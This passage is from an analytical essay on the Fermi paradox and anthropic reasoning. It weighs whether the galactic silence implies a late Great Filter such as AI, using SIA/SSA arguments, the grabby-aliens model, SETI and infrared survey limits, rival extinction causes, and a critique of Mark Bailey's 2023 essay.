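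The argument so far assumes that people with experiences like ours exist only on young planets. But an expanding civilisation could run computer simulations of its own past, or of other people's, and the simulated people might have exactly our experiences. Xu supposes that such a civilisation would simulate a trillion times as many of these people per galaxy as would exist in a galaxy where every young civilisation fails. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one. Even a one in a million chance that such simulations are possible and their inhabitants conscious would outweigh everything else. Xu concludes that SIA implies we are simulated, and provides very little evidence about late filters outside the simulation.

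Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA, and the reply is less reassuring than it might appear. If we assume that we are not simulated, perhaps because our choices would matter far more in that case, we no longer count the simulated people and Grace's argument applies in full. If we are simulated, our prospects are still poor. Simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would take far more resources than simulating one confined to a single planet, so most simulations would presumably stop before anyone in them reached other stars.

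A natural response is that something must be wrong with SIA. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment against it, physicists are left with two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher who believes in SIA tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people think the physicists should do the experiment.

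In *The Noonday argument* (2023), Brian Lacki, an astronomer with the SETI project Breakthrough Listen, rejects the kind of reasoning behind the doomsday argument. When SSA is applied to everything one knows about oneself, it makes a hypothesis less probable in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers the hypothesis contains. In the paper's first version (2021), Lacki objected that this leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. As an illustration, suppose the initial probability of solipsism is one in a billion. If eight billion people exist, the chance of being in your exact situation is one in eight billion, but if you are alone, it is certain. Taking your situation into account therefore multiplies the odds of solipsism by eight billion, which makes them about eight to one in favour.

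In Lacki's framework, facts about where one happens to be do not bear directly on theories of the physical world. The doomsday argument then fails for people who apply it to themselves, and we have to learn how dangerous a technology is by studying it. Lacki admits that the framework has open problems. But a rule that leads to solipsism and another that makes experiments unnecessary are a poor basis for forecasting human extinction, and Grace's argument deserves much less confidence than its factor of ten billion suggests.

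### Machines that arrive just behind their own light

Our existence also bears on the visibility objection, which is that an AI that destroyed its makers would spread and be seen. We could see such an AI only between the arrival of its light and the arrival of its machines. After that, nobody would be here to look, or at least nobody would find the sky empty.

At high speed this interval is very short. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. A front of machines moving at 99.9% of the speed of light would take about 100 years longer, so a civilisation at the far side would have a century to notice them. If the machines had been due to arrive in 1900, astronomers would have needed to spot them with nineteenth-century telescopes.

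Olson and Ord give formulas that extend this to the whole universe. Let M be the number of expansions that we would expect to have started early enough for their light to have reached us by now. Machines moving at a fraction v of light speed fill a sphere whose radius is v times that of the light, and so whose volume is v³ times as large. On average, then, Mv³ of these expansions would already have reached us, and M(1 − v³) would be visible but not yet here. If expansions start independently and at random, the chance that a given place is still free is e^(−Mv³), and the chance that somebody living in a free place sees nothing is e^(−M(1 − v³)). For M = 5, this gives:

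| Speed of expansion | Warning time across 100,000 light years | Chance that a place is still free | Chance that a free place sees nothing | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 900,000 years | 99.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 54% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 2.6% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.7% |

The fourth column supports the near-light-speed reply. If we take as given that we live in a free place, an empty sky is very surprising if machines expand at half the speed of light, but not surprising at all if they expand at 99.9% of it. At the higher speed, expanding AIs might be fairly common in the universe without our having seen one.

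The last column gives the case against, because the two chances multiply to e^(−M), which doesn't depend on speed. Fast machines are hard to see coming, but they also leave very few places where observers could still exist. So if we count our existence as evidence, as SIA does, high speeds don't help explain why we see no aliens.

Olson and Ord found the same cancellation in their own calculation. Before any search of the sky, SIA divides the probability of each expansion speed v by v³, because slow expansion leaves more room for young civilisations. Someone who thought 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely would have to become 99.9% sure of the lower figure. A perfect search that found no expanding civilisations would exactly restore their original opinion. Olson and Ord leave open how close existing astronomy comes to a perfect search. They also treat the prediction about speed as a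 test, in which evidence that very fast spacecraft are practical would count against their use of SIA and the pessimism about human survival that follows from it.

The date at which we exist raises a similar difficulty, which does not depend on SIA. High speed can explain why we have had no warning of the machines, but not why they haven't already arrived. Suppose that expansions began in the Milky Way about once every billion years on average. At nearly the speed of light, each would fill the galaxy in little more than 100,000 years, so the galaxy would be full soon after the first one began. The chance that none had begun in the last five billion years would be e^(−5), or 0.7% again. Nearly all the civilisations that ever reached our stage would have done so earlier, before anyone had expanded, so it would be odd to find ourselves among the few that came later.

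### Grabby aliens

One could avoid the difficulty by supposing that expansions have only recently become common. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which this happens. In the model, a civilisation is "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the regions it occupies, and prevents civilisations like ours from appearing there. The model has three unknowns: how steeply the appearance rate of grabby civilisations rises with time, how common they are overall, and how fast they expand.

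The steepness comes from hard steps, like the slow locks in Hanson's story of the burglar. If life has to pass n hard steps, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as t to the power n. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from Earth's history, on the reasoning that the time left over at the end should be about as long as each hard step took. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, out of a habitable span of about 5.4 billion, which suggests four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve. They use six as their middle estimate and consider three to twelve plausible. With n at six, only 1/64 of the grabby civilisations that would have appeared by now had appeared when the universe was half its present age. Most of the expansion is therefore recent, so an empty region today is not very surprising.

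The same steep rise creates the puzzle that Hanson and colleagues set out to solve, which is why we are here so early. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support life, nearly all advanced life should appear on them in the distant future, after far more time for the hard steps. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon have filled the universe, so any civilisation that evolves in unoccupied space must do so before then.

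(We can be both late and early because the comparisons differ. We are late compared with when a galaxy full of expanders would have filled up, and early compared with when life could still arise if nobody expanded.)

If we are typical of the places and times where grabby civilisations begin, our date then gives an estimate of how common they are. The empty sky gives an estimate of how fast they expand. At a typical date of origin, they already hold between a third and a half of the universe, and a region visible from here would usually look far larger than the full Moon. We see none, which is very unlikely unless they expand at more than about a third of the speed of light, and the paper's conclusion puts the figure above half. At such speeds, any close enough to see would probably have reached us already, and "they would be here now instead of us". The paper estimates that 40% to 50% of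 the universe is already occupied, that each grabby civilisation will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

These figures depend heavily on how one reasons about observers. A larger version of the model, with eight uncertain quantities, gives opposite answers under the two rules. SIA makes it almost certain that many grabby civilisations exist in the part of the universe that we could ever reach. SSA, with young civilisations as the class of observers, makes it about 85% likely that there are none. That contradicts the 2021 paper, even though that paper in effect used SSA too. Much of the disagreement is about whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. If they can, SSA favours grabby aliens after all, but if they cannot, we are not especially early and need no grabby aliens to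 explain our date. Telescopes may eventually provide evidence about these planets, but they can't be expected to settle the dispute between SIA and SSA.

An AI that has killed its makers also counts as grabby if it spreads and leaves visible changes. (*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) keeps the model's limits on numbers but doubts that the changes would be visible.) So the model weakens the visibility objection at great distances, where a hostile AI might be on its way to us without our knowing. It does not show that AI explains the silence, because fast colonists who had kept control of their machines would be just as hard to see. The model also has only about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, and something other than their speed must explain their rarity.

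Under the model, civilisations that fail young can explain the silence of our own galaxy only if very few civilisations ever become grabby. Hanson and colleagues write R for the number of civilisations at our stage for each one that becomes grabby. With n at six, R has to exceed ten thousand before we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in the Milky Way, and ten million before we should expect one that is active now, even if each lasts a million years. Someone who thinks that humanity is typical, and that there is a 10% chance of an AI killing us and spreading to other galaxies, is committed to an R of ten or less. That person should put the odds at about a thousand to one against our galaxy ever having held another civilisation for an AI to destroy.

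## Whether the silence needs explaining, and whether it points to AI, 2017–2026

If our galaxy has never held another civilisation, no disaster is needed to explain its silence. In the grabby aliens model, the conclusion that the galaxy is empty relies on an assumed risk to humanity. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue more directly, in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, that nobody had good reason to be sure the galaxy was full of civilisations, and that the apparent paradox comes from the way people use the Drake equation.

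### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

People usually multiply single estimates for each factor in the equation, which can make the silence look more surprising than it should. Suppose the galaxy would have a million civilisations if life began on every suitable planet, and we give even odds to life beginning on all of them or on only one in a trillion trillion. The average of those two fractions is about a half, so the equation gives half a million civilisations and the silence looks astonishing. Yet the same odds imply an even chance that the galaxy is empty.

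The toy example in the paper has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying nine of these gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Sandberg and colleagues instead repeatedly drew all nine factors at random from their ranges, and got an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time. The expected number of civilisations, averaged over all the draws, is still 100, but a minority of draws with high values account for most of that average. In half of the draws, the expected number is below nine.

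For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues first measured uncertainty by how much published estimates disagree. Estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. They repeatedly picked a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100. Even so, in 30% of cases N was below 1, which they treat as our being alone in the galaxy. In 10% of cases it was below one ten-billionth, which would leave us alone in the observable universe.

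They then replaced the published values with their own judgement of what science leaves open. They spread L, for instance, evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 years to ten billion. The origin of life got by far the widest range. They treat it as a chemical accident that happens at a rate λ per unit of volume and time, so that the fraction of planets on which it happens at least once is

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

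where V is the volume of suitable chemicals and t is the time available. V alone is uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude, since the reactions might need thin films in a few warm places. λ is more uncertain still, because the chance of assembling a working molecule by luck may fall exponentially with its size. Sandberg and colleagues gave λVt a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N is then 27 million but the median is only 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

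Nearly all of that 38% comes from that one curve. With the other factors at their middle values, we are alone in the observable universe if life begins on fewer than about one suitable planet in thirty trillion, and the curve gives this a probability of 39%. Nobody has measured how wide the curve should be, and a chemist who was confident that life starts easily would still face the paradox. But the result doesn't depend much on where the curve is centred, so the argument requires only that life might be extremely rare. Making life ten orders of magnitude more likely changes little, and with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the two probabilities are still 41% and 32%.

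### What the silence changes

Sandberg and colleagues next asked how far the silence should move these figures. The answer depends on what we suppose we have observed.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fraction of planets with life | Median L in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None taken into account | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
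| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million |

The last two columns matter most for the argument about AI. Evidence changes our estimates most where we were least sure, and we were far less sure about the origin of life than about how long civilisations last (L). The absence of settlers cuts the median for life by 37 orders of magnitude and leaves the median for L unchanged. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox is "unfounded". If an author fixes the biological factors at optimistic values, as Michael Garrett did in 2024, the silence can change only the estimate of L.

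Sandberg and colleagues say the conclusion would change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than about seven orders of magnitude. It would also change for anyone who accepts SIA. A universe where life begins on one planet in 10³⁸ would then become 10³⁸ times less probable relative to one where life begins on every planet, and Grace's argument for a late filter would apply again.

Observations of other planets could narrow the range without any such rule. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how many planets astronomers would have to examine for signs of life and technology. About 100 habitable planets would be enough to show that life is common and technology rare, which they think would place the filter in our recent evolutionary past or our immediate future. Showing that both are rare would take about 3,000, because so few of the planets would have life that could develop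 technology. If a survey of 60 planets found neither, it would show only that at most 64% of inhabited planets have detectable technology, and even that assumes life is as common as the survey allows, on one planet in twenty. The space telescopes for such a survey are still proposals.

### How much of the sky anyone has searched

The table also shows how much depends on which version of the silence the evidence supports. Radio searches support only the weak versions. Astronomers have made more than 200 searches for technology since 1960, most of them for radio signals, according to *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026). In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) calculated how much of the possible search space the larger searches had covered.

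The target was any transmitter within about 33,000 light years that was at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. A complete search would cover the whole sky at every frequency from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, and would detect signals of broad or narrow bandwidth, including those that repeat only once a year. Together with sensitivity, distance and polarisation, these requirements define an eight-dimensional search volume. The searches had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it, which is equivalent to examining about 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans, or a small swimming pool.

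The number in this comparison depends on where one draws the boundaries. An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues, which *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) converts into seawater, ran from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last for a century or for three billion years. The volume also doesn't give the probability of finding a signal. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the calculation ignores where signals are likely to be, so much of the unsearched volume may hold nothing worth searching for.

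Wright and colleagues have another result that escapes this objection. One large search examined 692 stars at frequencies between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz and found nothing. If space were filled with one-megawatt transmitters, about a light year apart and broadcasting continuously in all directions, that search could have missed every one. Wright and colleagues dislike the word "silence" because it suggests that somebody has listened thoroughly, and for radio they are right. (Civilisations might also use detectable transmitters only briefly, as Garrett has since proposed.)

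### What the waste-heat surveys rule out

The filter argument relies less on the absence of radio signals than on the absence of stars and galaxies rebuilt to harvest their energy, whose waste heat an infrared telescope would pick up. Astronomers call a swarm of energy collectors around a star a Dyson sphere. A civilisation that uses the energy of a whole galaxy is Type III on the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

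For individual stars, the limits are tight only nearby. In a sample of 270,000 stars within about 330 light years, *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) puts the fraction that could have a Dyson sphere near room temperature, catching 90% of the star's light, at less than one in 50,000. For a sample of 290 million stars reaching out to 16,000 light years, the limit is one in 1,250, so about 230,000 of them could have such spheres without contradicting the survey.

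Whole galaxies are in some ways easier to search. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) concluded from the catalogue of the WISE infrared telescope that Type III civilisations are very rare in the local universe. The fuller survey in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) covered 100,000 galaxies. According to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), none gave off more than 85% of its starlight as waste heat, and only 50 were consistent with more than half. Wright, who had worked on the survey, still called its limits weak, because 85% is close to the most starlight that any technology could take.

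Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, have since looked for much smaller fractions. They modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies, and tested whether they could recover artificial waste heat added to the data. They could detect a civilisation that used 4% to 5% of the starlight in old galaxies that form few new stars, but it would have to use about 20% in spiral galaxies like ours, where warm dust glows at similar wavelengths. They found no such civilisation and concluded that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms taking a quarter of the starlight.

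These limits imply a minimum size for the filter. Hanson's figure of at least 20 orders of magnitude assumes that we would have noticed an expansion from any old star in view. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, the 2.6% limit means that fewer than about one star in four trillion has produced a civilisation of that kind, so the filter is at least 12 to 13 orders of magnitude. The survey of 100,000 galaxies gives about 15, but only for civilisations that take nearly all the light. The rest of Hanson's 20 depends on the judgement that ordinary astronomy would have revealed anything so conspicuous.

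All this concerns energy use about 20 orders of magnitude greater than ours. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours, applying their method to the Sun's neighbourhood. That astronomer could not be confident that we exist until we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light years.

### Dull civilisations and lunar dust

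The surveys do not rule out a galaxy with many civilisations that never build anything so large. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, thinks we live in such a galaxy. Following a principle of "radical mundanity", Corbet prefers the least exotic explanation that physics allows. On this view, technology levels off somewhat above our own, and the galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations at that level. They build no Dyson spheres or permanent beacons, and they eventually stop exploring by robot probe.

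Corbet uses an illustrative figure of 100,000 civilisations, the logarithmic midpoint between one and ten billion. Their probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, and each civilisation stops exploring after meeting 100 others. By then it has explored for about 1.85 million years and reached about 1,800 light years from home. It stops because new encounters teach it little, while there is a continuing risk that self-copying intelligent probes will turn dangerous. In this explanation, AI gives civilisations a reason to stay at home but does not have to destroy them.

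The argument requires every civilisation to stop, which Corbet concedes may be its weakest part. If there are 100,000 civilisations, the chance that they all stop is at least even only if each has no more than about a 1 in 144,000 chance of carrying on. The supposed plateau is also doubtful. Corbet supports it partly by describing AI as still far from general intelligence, a claim that has become harder to defend in the year since.

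An alien artefact in the Solar System would refute the proposal, but few people have looked for one. Optical searches near the Earth in the early 1980s found nothing, according to *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025), which tests a way of using the Earth's shadow to screen out human satellites. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that most of the Solar System has never been seen at high resolution. Probes might be only 1 to 10 metres across, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites the argument that this makes our failure to notice any unsurprising. Hart's premise that nobody is here is much less secure for small machines than for colonists who would have taken over the Earth.

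Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, gives a good reason to look for traces of past civilisations. Suppose that the first six factors of the Drake equation multiply to one new civilisation per year, and that each lasts a thousand years. Only a thousand would exist today, too far apart for us to have noticed. But about ten billion would have existed over the history of the galaxy, or one for every ten stars. Unlike a radio search, a search for what they left behind does not have to catch a civilisation while it is transmitting.

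The remains could also have reached us by accident. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and starlight would push the finest grains out of its planetary system. Some would end up in the soil of the Moon. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) considers what we could learn from a cubic metre of that soil about the number of past civilisations. Such a count would help to show whether the filter is early or late, though civilisations that died before doing much in space would leave no grains. The count would also provide very little evidence about what killed any of the civilisations.

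Crawford expects civilisations to have been rare, because one or more of the biological steps is improbable. The only alternative Crawford finds plausible is that they are all hiding from us, which would require many independent civilisations to follow the same rule.

### Other causes for the same silence

Suppose, in spite of all this, that civilisations are common and the filter lies ahead. It still doesn't follow that AI is the cause. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, blames engineered disease, in a model that first appeared in 2017. If E people or groups can each end their civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, then the chance that it survives for y years is

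C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P). Sotos takes a million people able to act, and gives each a one-in-a-billion chance of acting in any year. The median lifetime is then about 700 years. After 80 times as long, or 56,000 years, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ survives, which is as deep as any filter needs to be.

About a million people might one day have the necessary skill, if every hospital employed a few to design viruses for treating cancer. Sotos counted more than 1.5 million names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more articles. Sotos also argues that the danger would be universal. Evolution needs hereditary information, copying it produces errors, and some errors cause disease. Any intelligent species that wants to live will therefore learn to edit its own hereditary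 information, and the skill used to cure genetic diseases can also be used to cause them.

The filter is this deep only if every civilisation has nearly the same E and P. Sotos points out that variation among the people within a civilisation makes its survival less likely, because one person who is certain to act is enough to end it. Variation between civilisations has the opposite effect. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand is a thousand times safer than the rest, with a median lifetime of 700,000 years. After 56,000 years about 95% of these are still alive, so roughly one in a thousand of all civilisations has survived, instead of one in 10²⁴. The filter also depends on civilisations staying at home for a very long time. If settling other stars takes a thousand years, 37% of civilisations survive long enough to do it.

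The equation is not specific to biology. Sotos says that E could include machine intelligences, if they had the means to end a civilisation, and that the model could apply to civilisations of networked machines threatened by malicious software. If AI developers replaced the virus designers and both numbers stayed the same, the result would still be 700 years, and the model would fit the silence equally well.

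Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a gentler cause of extinction, falling birth rates. Women worldwide had an average of 2.2 children each in 2023, barely above the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. If the average falls to 1.35, as Dougan projects, the world's population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, drop to a billion by 2300, and reach 10,000, which Dougan treats as the threshold of extinction, around the year 3000. At 0.6 children per woman, it would reach 10,000 by 2434. Dougan argues that aliens would die out in the same way, since any species with a civilisation would have few predators, good medicine, contraception and things it would rather do than raise children.

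This extrapolates about sixty years of data over a thousand years. The decline would also have to continue in every group, because any group that kept having more than two surviving children per couple would eventually make up most of the population. Even by Dougan's own forecast, two billion people would remain in 2200, with well over a century of further technology to help them leave Earth.

Dougan then asks why we don't see the machines that such a civilisation would have built to replace its missing workers. Dougan's answer is that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop working when the last of their makers dies. Otherwise, the argument goes, we would see them colonising the galaxy. But a probe that copies itself could do that without being conscious. The argument also depends on many civilisations having existed, which Sandberg and colleagues dispute. Dougan concludes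 from the silence that AI will never be more than a tool, while other authors conclude from it that AI destroys its makers.

Prokopenko, Ay, Dougan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, treat the silence as consistent with a filter in our past. They conjecture that the hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells the code specifies that machinery, so the two had to arise together. They also describe a rival account, by Mills and colleagues, in which no step was intrinsically improbable and complex life had to wait until conditions on Earth were suitable.

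There is nothing wrong with a researcher exploring an early filter and a late one in the same year. It does show how little the silence does to choose between them. The rule for comparing two explanations, A and B, is

P(A | silence) / P(B | silence) = P(A) / P(B) × P(silence | A) / P(silence | B)

The last ratio measures how much better A predicts the silence than B does. If A is an AI that kills its makers and then stops working, and B is an engineered plague, each leaves a planet from which nothing spreads. If they are equally reliable, the ratio is one, and observing the silence doesn't change the odds between them. In the earlier example with four fates, the odds between an AI that kills its makers and then stops working and the other quiet fates stayed at one to three throughout, even after applying SIA.

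The visibility objection counts against AI but not against these rivals, since a plague or a falling birth rate leaves nothing behind that could colonise the galaxy. Anyone who wants to single out AI therefore needs evidence that nearly every civilisation would build it, that it would kill them more reliably than their other inventions, and that it would then fail to spread.

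## Mark Bailey's case to the intelligence community, 2023

In a May 2023 essay, Mark Bailey tried to single out AI as the filter by ruling out other candidates. Bailey was then chair of the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University, a US government school for intelligence officers. Bailey argued that Earth is an average planet, so life should be common, and some event must usually stop it. He added that people underestimate such events because only survivors can estimate them. He considered natural disasters too rare to be the filter, climate change too slow, and nuclear weapons too well controlled. That left technologies that are hard to control, and he saw AI as the best example.

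### Whether Earth is an average planet

Bailey begins with the Copernican principle, which holds that we should not assume our situation is special. He argues that calling life rare violates this principle because it makes Earth an outlier among rocky planets. He takes the Kepler space telescope's discovery of many Earth-like planets as confirmation.

But a planet with observers is not a random planet, because of the observation selection effect that Bostrom described. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) applies the principle more carefully. It holds that Earth should be typical of planets that have observers, which leaves open how many such planets there are.

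Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, compare us to sleepers who are woken only if someone draws a white ball from an urn of red and white balls. The sleepers will see a white ball when they wake, whether half the balls are white or only one in a billion is.

Finding more habitable planets does not help either. Balbi and Lingam assume that the chance of life beginning on a habitable planet is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude, down to a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵. If the galaxy had only ten such planets, the existence of life on Earth would make us 95% confident that the chance is above 1.5%. With ten million planets, the limit drops to one in ten million, because life would probably arise somewhere even if the chance on each planet were very small. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, similarly conclude that our existence counts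 only against theories on which observers would probably never have arisen anywhere.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, disagree that our existence is uninformative. When a coin lands heads many times in a row, we judge whether it is fair by asking how likely a fair coin was to produce that run, even though the run has already happened. They treat humanity's existence the same way and exclude, at 95% confidence, theories that predict fewer than about 0.05 communicating civilisations in the observable universe. When they apply this limit to their own version of the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe drops from 26% to 2.4%. For our galaxy it drops only from 48% to 32%, which still leaves about a one in three chance that the galaxy has no other civilisation for AI to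 destroy.

Bailey also restates the filter as an event that usually prevents intelligent life from emerging, because Hanson's version includes a highly improbable step, which Bailey thinks makes Earth exceptional. Bailey calls the two versions logically equivalent but says only Hanson's is biased. This can't be right, because equivalent claims are true in exactly the same circumstances, so no evidence can favour one over the other. Bailey's wording also describes an early filter, which AI cannot be, because intelligent life has to exist before it can build AI. Elsewhere Bailey describes an event that stops life from spreading through space. AI could be that event, but Earth's being average is no reason to prefer this version.

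Bailey also argues that life begins easily because thermodynamics favours living systems and because organisms thrive in places on Earth that biologists once thought uninhabitable. Those organisms show how far life can spread once it exists, but not how it starts. His stronger argument is that simple life on Jupiter's moon Europa would make the origin of life a less likely filter, as Bostrom said of simple life on Mars. If that life had arisen independently, the selection effect would not weaken the evidence, as *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) points out, because we did not have to find ourselves in a galaxy with a second living planet.

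### What survivors miss

The next step concerns the record of past disasters. Let C be a catastrophe in some past period and E the fact that we exist now. Let Q be the chance that our ancestors would survive the catastrophe if it happened. If it did not happen, Bailey assumes that we would certainly be here. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(C | E) = Q × P(C) / (1 − P(C) + Q × P(C))

The denominator adds the probabilities of the two ways we could have come to exist: there was no catastrophe, or there was one and our ancestors survived it. Since Q is at most one, the result can never be greater than P(C), so survivors find catastrophes in their past less often than catastrophes happen.

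The model comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, whose 2007 paper *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* gives the example of a disaster that has a 50% chance of happening and that we would have a 10% chance of surviving. Only about 9% of survivors would find such a disaster in their past, so anyone who estimated the risk from the historical record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the disaster were impossible to survive, nobody alive would find one in their past, however common such disasters were.

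The formula is sound, but Bailey draws the wrong conclusion from it. Natural catastrophes are more likely to be the Great Filter if they are more frequent than the record suggests, but Bailey says they are less likely. Suppose that life on a planet has to survive a hundred successive periods, each with the risks in Ćirković's example. Its chance of surviving each period is 55%, so its chance of surviving them all is about one in 10²⁶, which is low enough for any Great Filter. Somebody who relied on the survivors' record would put that chance at about one in 5,000. Ćirković therefore warns that the universe may be much more hostile to life than Earth's history suggests.

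### The sixty-billionth human

Bailey then turns to the future and the doomsday argument. Suppose that you are roughly the 60 billionth human ever born, and that there are two possible futures, which you consider equally likely at first. In one, a catastrophe limits the total number of humans to 100 billion. In the other, humanity spreads beyond Earth and the total reaches about 10¹⁸. Bailey divides 60 billion by each total to get the chance of your position in each future, and calculates:

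P(expansion | position) = (0.0006 × 0.5) / (0.0006 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.001

The figure of 0.6 is correct for a total of 100 billion. But 0.0006 is 60 billion divided by 10¹⁴, not by the 10¹⁸ that Bailey states. With the stated total, it should be 0.00000006, and the probability of expansion is then about 0.0000001, or one in ten million. (Strictly, these fractions give the chance of being among the first 60 billion people, not of being exactly the 60 billionth. The ratio between the two futures is the same either way, so this slip does no harm.)

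Correcting the arithmetic makes the outlook ten thousand times worse only because the imagined future has more people in it. Brewer and colleagues report that the statistician Radford Neal rejects this penalty on large populations. He argues that your birth number shows only that at least 60 billion people will have lived. Both futures meet that condition, so the odds stay even, as they also do under SIA. Brewer and colleagues keep the penalty but regard it as modest evidence, which good independent information about the future could outweigh. The answer therefore ranges from one in ten million to one in two, depending on whether one accepts a disputed rule of probability.

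Bailey's doomsday scenario, in which humanity ends after 100 billion births, is also an odd choice. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of people already born at about 117 billion, which is past that limit. Bailey's own count leaves 40 billion births, which would take nearly 300 years at the rate of 140 million a year given in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016). That paper defends the doomsday argument and calculates an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year for this century. Neither its calculation nor Bailey's uses astronomical observations or facts about AI, so both would give the same result in a galaxy full of aliens, and neither indicates what would end humanity.

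### Crossing off the other causes

To set natural causes aside, Bailey relies on Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They reason from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is

e^(−μt)

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, our chance of lasting this long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000 a year, since at that rate our chance would have been one in ten.

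This inference looks open to the problem that the survivorship formula describes, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check for it. They suppose that humans must take some further step, such as inventing science, before they can study their own past. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that took this step before dying out would mostly have taken it early, after a short history, whereas humans took it after a long one. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The limits fail only if early science was almost impossible, which the researchers consider implausible.

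Natural disasters are therefore unlikely to kill us soon. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* supports this for disasters of cosmic origin, using a method designed to avoid survivorship bias. But these limits concern the survival of species and planets that already exist. We cannot infer from them how hard it was for life to begin, or for simple cells to become complex ones. A planet where life never begins adds to the silence without any extinction taking place. Bailey cites the 2019 paper to support the view that the filter is probably of a civilisation's own making. That paper argues only that humanity's extinction is more likely to come from human causes than from natural ones, and does not discuss the filter.

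Its lead author has since argued for an early filter. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, studied when life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence appeared on Earth. They conclude that these transitions would normally take longer than Earth stays habitable, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. As Hanson's burglar illustrates, the dates cannot rule out even extremely improbable transitions. The conclusion therefore depends on prior assumptions about how improbable the steps could be, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that something like humans was a more predictable outcome. Whether the filter is early remains an open question, which a limit on human extinction can't settle.

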